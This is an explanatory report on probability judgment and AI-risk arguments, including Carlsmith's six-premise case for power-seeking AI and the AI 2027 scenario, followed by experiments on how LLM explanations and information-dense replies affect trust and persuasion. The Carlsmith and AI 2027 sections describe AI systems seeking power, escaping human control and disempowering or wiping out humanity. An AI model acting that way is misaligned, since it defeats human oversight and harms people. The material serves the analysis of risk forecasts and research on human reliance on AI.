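A much larger retest favours Kahneman on Linda. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, recruited 1,032 people and got average estimates of 10 for bank tellers and 19 for bank tellers and feminists, or 20 with the clearer wording. However, they found no such effect for a second character, a rebellious artist's son called James. People did not think he was more likely to be a Republican and an artist than to be a Republican.

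The effect is real but depends on the details. The experiments with separate groups are probably the better guide to how people read forecasts, because a reader usually sees one version of a story, without a shorter one to compare it with.

### Describing an event in parts

Breaking an event into its possible forms can also raise its judged probability. This is the central idea of support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler presented in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. As Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, set it out, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

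P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s is the support that a person finds for each description. Replacing H with a list of the ways it could happen (called unpacking) can increase s(H), because the list reminds people of cases they had forgotten or makes familiar ones stand out.

For example, suppose a reader finds 2 units of support for "humans lose control of AI" and 8 for "humans keep control". The reader then judges the probability of losing control to be 2/10, or 20%. If a writer lists three ways of losing control and the reader's support for that side rises to 4, the judged probability becomes 4/12, or 33%. If the writer instead lists several ways of keeping control and support for that side rises to 14, the judged probability of losing control falls to 2/16, or about 13%. So unpacking can make a good outcome seem more probable as easily as a bad one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne,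 for instance, unpack the idea that things will turn out all right into four ways of surviving, such as a ban on AI research or scientific barriers to it.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that named three more conditions, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". The doctors with the short list gave 50% to everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, and those with the long list gave it 69%. Here the longer list probably corrected a mistake, since some doctors seem to have given too little thought to appendicitis.

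In a second experiment, 52 experienced doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live for between one and ten years, or live for more than ten. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Every group's estimate was too high compared with published survival rates. Naming an outcome seems to have made the doctors judge it more probable. Forgetting the other outcomes is unlikely to explain this, because doctors know that a patient might live for five more years.

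Medical students gave the same man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay when asked about survival, and a 21% chance of dying there when asked about death. With only two possibilities, the estimates added up to 99%, so people did not simply overestimate whatever they had to judge.

Unpacking a claim into examples doesn't always make it seem more probable, and can make it seem less so. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. The average answer to the plain questions was 56 out of 100. When the question included a likely example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), the average was 57. When it included an unlikely one, such as horses, the average fell to 45. They had earlier found that people thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other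 natural cause" less probable than death from a natural cause.

They suggest that people sometimes average the support for the examples instead of adding it up. Similar averaging might explain why weak reasons dilute strong ones. If the same thing happens with AI risk, a catastrophe could seem less probable when a warning lists some strange-sounding routes to it than when the warning lists none, even though an extra route can't make the catastrophe less probable.

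### Carlsmith's six premises

None of these experiments concerned AI, but Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 is a good test of the arithmetic. (An existential catastrophe is roughly one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.) Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
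|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would gain them. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
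| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5% |

The conclusion's probability is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about one in twenty, even though Carlsmith rated four of the six premises more likely than not and none below 40%.

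Some of the probabilities depend heavily on the order of the premises. He gave the fourth premise 65% partly because the second and third, if true, mean that people are probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. On its own, the fourth premise would be much less likely. He gave the fifth only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still much less severe than humans losing control.

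He had limited confidence in the result. Low and high guesses for each premise gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also thought the result was slightly too low, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

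Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is at least double his original, but small increases in several premises are enough to double a product like this. With hypothetical probabilities of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% for the first five premises, and the sixth still at 95%, the product is about 10%, although no premise has moved by more than 12 percentage points.

The number of premises is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to a different set of claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is reassuring, but it isn't strong evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he already knew the longer version's answer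 and was trying to be consistent.

### Yudkowsky's two warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote Soares's book, has warned about both ways of misjudging such arguments. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, he asked readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions. In a companion essay, *Burdensome Details* (2007), he imagined someone predicting a war fought with nanotechnology after China refuses to sign a treaty, and questioned how this person could know it would be China. He advised treating each detail as a burden that needs its own evidence, however well it fits the story.

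His other warning was that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was Nate Silver, a well-known election forecaster, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but estimates made this way tend to be too low for three reasons, and Carlsmith lists versions of all three as cautions about his own estimate.

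When people estimate the chance of a later stage, they find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate has lasting appeal and a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, and a 50% chance that the candidate is a fad with a 10% chance of passing each. Before the race, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably not a fad, and now has an 82% chance of passing the second. The true chance of passing all six is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each number takes the earlier successes into account.

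People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If six steps each deserve 98%, the conclusion should get about 89%, but a forecaster who never goes above 90% on a step will give it at most 53%. With twenty such steps, the forecaster will give at most 12% when the answer should be about 67%.

Finally, a list of stages can leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. In that case, multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the probability of only one path, rather than the total probability of the outcome.

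"Burdensome details" applies to people who judge a whole story by how coherent it seems, while the multiple-stage fallacy is a danger for people who split a claim into steps and multiply the probabilities. In both cases, it helps to ask whether the conclusion would still hold if a given detail were false. If it would, as with China's part in the nanotechnology war, the detail makes the story less probable but has little bearing on the conclusion. If it wouldn't, the multiplication should include the detail's probability, assuming the earlier steps are true.

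Keeping an argument short doesn't avoid the problem either. Carlsmith points out that using only a few premises, or simply guessing the probability of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to be true. He was still uneasy about the longer version, which seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong.

People also disagree about whether catastrophe or survival requires many things to happen. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six premises to all be true, so it is avoided if any one of them is false. Soares has argued that survival requires many things to go right. Both descriptions can be accurate, because each of Carlsmith's premises can come true in several ways. But a reader who multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises will tend to be less worried than one who multiplies the probabilities of Soares's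 conditions for survival.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. China steals one of the models in February 2027, the company develops a superhuman AI programmer in March, and superintelligence follows months later. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

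As a single claim, this scenario has dozens of parts, and nobody should think it at all likely to come true as written. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented it instead as an exercise, like the war games that the US military runs about Taiwan. They explained that working through the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They also wanted to make predictions concrete enough for people to check later. Tversky and Kahneman accepted similar uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they considered it highly misleading to rely on scenarios to estimate probabilities.

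The dates in *AI 2027* came from separate statistical models, which a blogger who writes as titotal criticized at length in June 2025. One of the models extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then infinitely many doublings take *T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T* months. So if the first takes four and a half months, AI could handle tasks of any length in under four years, however short the tasks it can do today. Titotal argued that there was too little evidence for such a curve and that the starting point barely affected the forecast. He also objected to attaching simple models to a gripping story and presenting them as rigorous research. Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but defended the idea that progress would speed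 up.

Only the objection to the packaging concerns the effect of added detail. The story's details are not evidence for its dates, because a theft by China would be just as convincing if it were set in 2035. But a reader who finds the story convincing may believe the dates too.

The forecast dates have moved several times. At publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028, a year later than in the scenario. By November 2025 his forecast was "around 2030", and a new model that December predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the original model had. The team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In spring 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier again.

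They could grade the scenario only because it was so specific. Tversky and Kahneman similarly note that an inflation forecast of 6% to 9% is less likely to be right than one of 3% to 12%, but may be more useful.

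## Do longer explanations from a language model make people trust wrong answers?

Longer explanations probably do make people trust wrong answers when readers have no good way to check the answer. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers, whether right or wrong. In the best experiment on the length of these explanations, longer ones made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experiments that compared an explanation with no explanation had more mixed results. None of the questions in these experiments concerned AI risk.

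### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, and two readers estimate the chance that each answer is correct. Ann says 60% every time. She is well calibrated, because her confidence matches how often the model is right, but she can't tell which answers are wrong. Ben says 90% for each of the six right answers and 80% for each of the four wrong ones. He discriminates perfectly between right and wrong answers but is badly calibrated, since he gives an 80% chance to answers that are all wrong.

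Steyvers and colleagues measured both skills. For calibration, they sorted answers into groups by how confident people were in them and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share that are right|.

Ann's error is 0, and Ben's is 0.6 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.8 − 0| = 0.38. The measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Ann scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and Ben scores 1.

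Researchers can also work out a model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Users don't normally see this number. Steyvers and colleagues compared how well it tracks the truth with how well people's estimates do, and called the differences the "calibration gap" and the "discrimination gap".

### Longer explanations of the same answers

The team published their results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each person 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. Some people got multiple-choice questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level, and others got trivia. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so they are now old.

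In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default.

| Model | Questions | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | Multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 (2023) | Multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | Trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

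People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they were much too confident. The way the researchers chose the questions may explain part of that overconfidence, but it doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the answers apart. The researchers wanted questions that ranged from low to high model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5, for example, got 63% of the full set of multiple-choice questions right but only 55% of the ones chosen for the experiment. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been somewhat overconfident.

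The second experiment varied length. Another 179 people read explanations in one of three lengths, each worded to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 95 for GPT-4o mini and 64 for PaLM 2. The short ones had medians of 24 to 34 words, and the shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of confidence.

People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the nine-word versions, which gave no explanation. The evidence for both differences is strong. The results were 25 times as probable if long and short explanations affect confidence differently as they would be if the effect were the same. For short explanations compared with none, the ratio was over 100.

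The extra length could not have made the answers more accurate, because the models chose each answer before writing the explanation. It also didn't help people notice which answers were wrong. Discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions.

The longer explanations did add some substance, though. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they have the same velocity just afterward. In its short, confident explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that collisions conserve velocity, which is false. In the long one, it correctly cited the conservation of momentum and explained why two of the other options are wrong. A reader who knew some physics would have good reason to trust the long version more. But across all the questions, the extra material seems to have made both right and wrong answers more convincing.

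Wording also strongly affected people's confidence. They trusted an answer least when the model wrote "I am not sure", more when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and most when it wrote "I am sure". Participants saw each wording regardless of the model's hidden confidence, although UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025) described the two as linked. To simulate a model that sounded sure only when its confidence was high, Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the confidence. In this subset, discrimination rose from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models.

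These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. The matched responses also included many short explanations, which alone might have reduced overconfidence. However, a further experiment with 81 people gave similar results. In that experiment, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure, without any deliberate change in length.

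Better wording did not help people choose better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, people picked the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was unreliable but didn't know enough to choose a better one.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

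Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without explanations. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The questions came from a pool of 12, each of which fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. With each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer was a single sentence, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote the explanations in mid-2024, and each response was a paragraph of at most 180 words.

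| Theta's response | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. When Theta gave no sources, people rated its justifications 5.5 out of 7 on average for both right and wrong answers. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wanted to ask one, but only 28% did when it explained the wrong answer.

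Explanations can lead people to trust more wrong answers and still leave them with more right answers overall. Without sources, an explanation raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. At those rates, explanations help on balance if Theta is right more than about 30% of the time, since 11*p* is then greater than 4.6(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that Theta is right. This assumes that the two effects would stay the same for a more or less accurate system, which nobody has shown.

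Sources raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of the improvement on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had checked that the links were real and relevant. Fake or irrelevant links would presumably help less. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

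Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of these explanations from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. But the result makes sense, because readers can find a contradiction without knowing the answer. A longer explanation has more room for contradictions, though its length can also make them harder to notice.

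### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 125 people who had finished high school to five formats, with 25 people in each. Everyone judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were correct, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

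One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working on a problem, which can run to many hundreds of words. A third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterward, which argued for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

| Format | Word limit | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | All judgements correct |
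|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | None | 75% | 54% | 61% |
| Summary of the trace | 250 | 66% | 51% | 58% |
| Argument for the answer | 250 | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 250 each | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the paired arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones, which is an improvement. The group with no explanation also had the highest rate of false trust, which the researchers defined as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Its rate was 47%, compared with 41% for the paired arguments and 42% to 44% for the other formats.

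There is stronger evidence for a difference between one-sided and paired arguments. In an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided argument (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7). Comparing the two percentages directly, 58% and 47%, doesn't rule out chance, because each is based on only about 100 judgements.

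People accepted 66% of answers with the one-sided argument and 57% with the paired arguments, the same as with no explanation, even though the paired arguments could be twice as long as the one-sided ones. If people simply trusted longer explanations more, they should have accepted more answers with the pair. The position the extra words supported apparently mattered more than the number of words.

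The arguments against an answer weren't always good. For one problem that the model had solved correctly, the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but no actual mistake. Doubts like these might make people reject right answers too. In an earlier, smaller study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw contrastive explanations were less confident in their judgements than people who saw retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong. The participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted more right answers with paired arguments than with no explanation, but fewer than with a trace or a one-sided argument.

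People liked the one-sided argument best, although it was not the format that served them best. They said 83% of the time that it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the trace, which came from the model that produced the answer, 57% of the time.

### Is medium length best?

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) suggests that explanations can be too short as well as too long. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 items from a modified test of critical thinking, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion by GPT-5, OpenAI's default model in August 2025. The participants judged whether each AI response was correct. Eight were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning.

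The responses ran from 42 to 150 words. Friedman and colleagues divided them into thirds by length and estimated how likely people were to judge the responses in each third correctly.

| AI's response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. By these estimates, people caught about half of the errors in medium-length responses and far fewer in short or long ones.

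Each response had one fixed length, so the short, medium and long groups contained different questions. Only seven responses were wrong, an average of just over two per group. If the medium group had two, and 80% of people caught the error in one and 28% in the other, the average would be 54%, and a single obvious error would have produced the peak. Recruiting a thousand more people to judge the same 15 responses would make the averages more precise, but wouldn't show whether length or the choice of questions had caused the difference.

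Three groups are also too few to show the shape of a curve. The interval for medium-length wrong responses overlaps with the intervals for short and long ones, so the data are compatible with a much flatter line. The researchers formed the groups by dividing these responses into thirds, and other boundaries might move or remove the peak. Even a real peak near 70 words could depend on the task. Many participants noticed that a conclusion didn't fit the reasoning before it, and the best length for catching that kind of error may differ from the best length for catching a false fact.

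Friedman and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't controlled length systematically, and proposed a larger experiment comparing 50-, 100- and 150-word versions of the same information. Their medium-length result is worth testing, but for now it isn't good evidence against Steyvers and colleagues' finding, which came from showing the same questions with explanations of different lengths.

### What readers could check

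Steyvers, Kim and Palod's teams all chose questions that most of their participants couldn't answer. They had good reason to, since someone who knows the answer has little need for an explanation. But their results therefore describe people who had to judge an answer largely by how it was presented. In Wood and colleagues' experiment on environmental preservation, length clearly swayed only the students who could recall least about the subject.

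When people have other evidence, the results are less consistent. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people saw facts about a person and an AI's prediction about them, such as whether a student would pass a course. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right. Explanations made them follow both right and wrong predictions more often but didn't measurably change their accuracy. The neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations had similar average lengths, so this experiment tested the presence and tone of an explanation more than its length.

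Two studies from November 2026 found less harm. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people assessed claims with an AI's help, and the type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they wrongly relied on the AI. Participants could also see the evidence, and some compared it with the explanation to catch the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people followed 70% of correct advice without explanations and 75% with them. They overrode about the same share of wrong advice in both cases, 40% without explanations and 38% with them. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so explanations may have increased trust in right and wrong advice equally.

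Outside experiments, people can often check an answer but may not. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed about 369,000 user replies to checkable chatbot answers. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 29% of these replies. About 32% of the chatbots' answers used phrases that appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written web address. The rate of checking could be higher than 29%, because the records don't show whether users clicked on links or checked elsewhere.

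None of these researchers compared an explanation with a padded version of the same explanation. Steyvers and colleagues' long explanations also contained more reasoning, Kim and colleagues compared a paragraph with a sentence, and Palod and colleagues changed both format and length. The trial with padded peer reviews isolated length better, but it measured ratings of quality, not belief.

Like the participants in these experiments, readers of a chatbot's long argument about AI risk can't look up the right answer. They can still look for contradictions or ask the chatbot to argue the other side. But many of them will already have an opinion about AI, whereas few people have strong feelings about a physics question on colliding carts.

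## Are language models persuasive because they say more?

Language models are probably persuasive because they say more, but mainly because they make more factual claims and much less because they use more words. The evidence comes from three sets of experiments in 2025 and 2026, on British politics, charitable giving and conspiracy theories. None of them reports results for claims about AI risk. None varied the number of claims while holding the number of words fixed, so the evidence that claims matter more than words comes from comparing experiments that changed both.

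### Asking a model for facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

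For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as it could. Others added a technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, a gain of about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 2.8). Appealing to moral values was less persuasive than the basic instruction.

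The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim went with another 0.30 points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. Here that share is 58%, but the interval allows anything from under 1% to 98%. So instructions that produced more claims tended to persuade more, but the number of claims might account for nearly all of the difference between instructions or very little of it.

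Models received their instructions at random, so the instruction to use facts caused both the extra persuasion and the extra claims. But this doesn't show that the claims caused the persuasion. A model told to use facts may also write more words, sound more expert and make less small talk, and the main analyses did not hold any of these constant.

One result suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The team trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the AI then sent that reply. With openly available models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims should account for about a third of a point. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims.

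Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to increased persuasiveness by only 0.4 points. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises this under the heading "Information density drives persuasion more than personalisation". The comparison is fair, but "drives" is a little strong because the evidence is partly correlational.

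### AI against champion debaters

If models persuade by giving a lot of information quickly, human persuaders should struggle to match them. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, to argue for positions on ten British policy issues. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

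AI models moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters did. They also wrote longer replies, averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half.

The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. They invited the debaters back, and 43 spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Separately, the researchers limited some of the AI models to replies of human length and speed, aiming for 51 words and 92 seconds each.

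| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restriction removed the AI's entire lead over the coached debaters, the best human group, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

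The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day. If *E* is the length they wanted on average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's limit was

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, a model that had averaged 59 words halfway through would get a limit of (51 − 0.5 × 59) / 0.5 = 43 words for the rest. This matched the debaters' length on average, though not in each message.

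A larger problem is that length and speed changed together. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply has more time to think of objections or lose interest. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed one AI that wrote short replies instantly and another that wrote long ones slowly.

The researchers did consider whether long, fast messages left people too little time to think of counterarguments. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. At least as large a share of the AI's effect remained, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the remaining effects were too small to be conclusive.

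The restriction also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People rated both the strength of the restricted AI's arguments and how much they had learned 11.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by only six or seven points. This fits the idea that the restriction mainly removed information, although people may also say they learned little from an AI simply because it didn't convince them.

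Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Hackenburg and colleagues also put the numbers of words and claims into the same statistical model, which in effect compares conversations of the same length that contain different numbers of claims. The number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. This is the most direct comparison of the two, but it is still correlational. A persuader who fits more claims into the same number of words may also know the subject better or write better.

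The coached debaters' results are only weak evidence against the idea that saying more persuades people more. After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims, but they persuaded people only 1.0 point more (−0.5 to 2.5), which was not a significant improvement. The 54% increase was only about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The interval does not rule out the modest gain that an increase of that size would bring.

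The number of claims alone doesn't explain another comparison. The restricted AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, in replies of about the same length, but it was not more persuasive than they were.

The unrestricted AI kept its lead in an experiment with real money, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI that gave concrete facts about what donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The experiment did not limit how much the AI wrote, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the claims.

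### Half the words against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed the length of an AI's replies without slowing the AI down. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, such as the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, and gave their reasons. GPT-4 then wrote three replies arguing against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange. The researchers randomly assigned them to the usual version of the experiment or one of seven variations, three of which changed what the AI wrote.

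| Instruction to the AI | Words | Claims | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade (the usual version) | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Persuade, as briefly as possible | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Inform instead of persuading | 1,340 | 33.2 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 829 | 7.1 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Halving the words did not measurably weaken the effect. After adjusting for how strongly people initially believed the theory, the short version reduced belief by 2.7 points more than the usual one, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect only large differences, but the interval suggests that halving the words is unlikely to have reduced the 10.9-point effect by more than about 1.5 points.

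The version without evidence used 40% more words than the short version but was far less persuasive. It reduced belief by 7.2 points less than the usual version (2.8 to 11.4). On average, fewer than one of its seven claims was a specific fact. For instance, when someone believed that the Illuminati control the world, the AI compared running the world to organising a potluck dinner for thousands of guests.

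This is strong evidence that words alone aren't enough to persuade people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts. Costello and colleagues also told the AI to avoid counterarguments, critical thinking and alternative explanations, and it used stories and appeals to feeling instead. They therefore describe what they removed as a bundle of features.

When asked to be brief, the AI mostly cut attempts to build rapport, such as acknowledging the person's feelings and looking for common ground. It kept most of its evidence and rebuttals. Cutting selectively like this probably loses less than removing the same amount of text at random.

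### Words or claims?

Limiting an AI's length made it 4.2 points less persuasive in the debater experiment but had no measurable effect in the conspiracy experiment. The results differ partly because "short" meant different things. The short replies about conspiracy theories averaged 196 words, while those of the restricted AI in the debater experiment averaged 55. The conspiracy replies also kept about two thirds of the usual claims, compared with about one third for the restricted AI. Only the restricted AI had to wait before answering.

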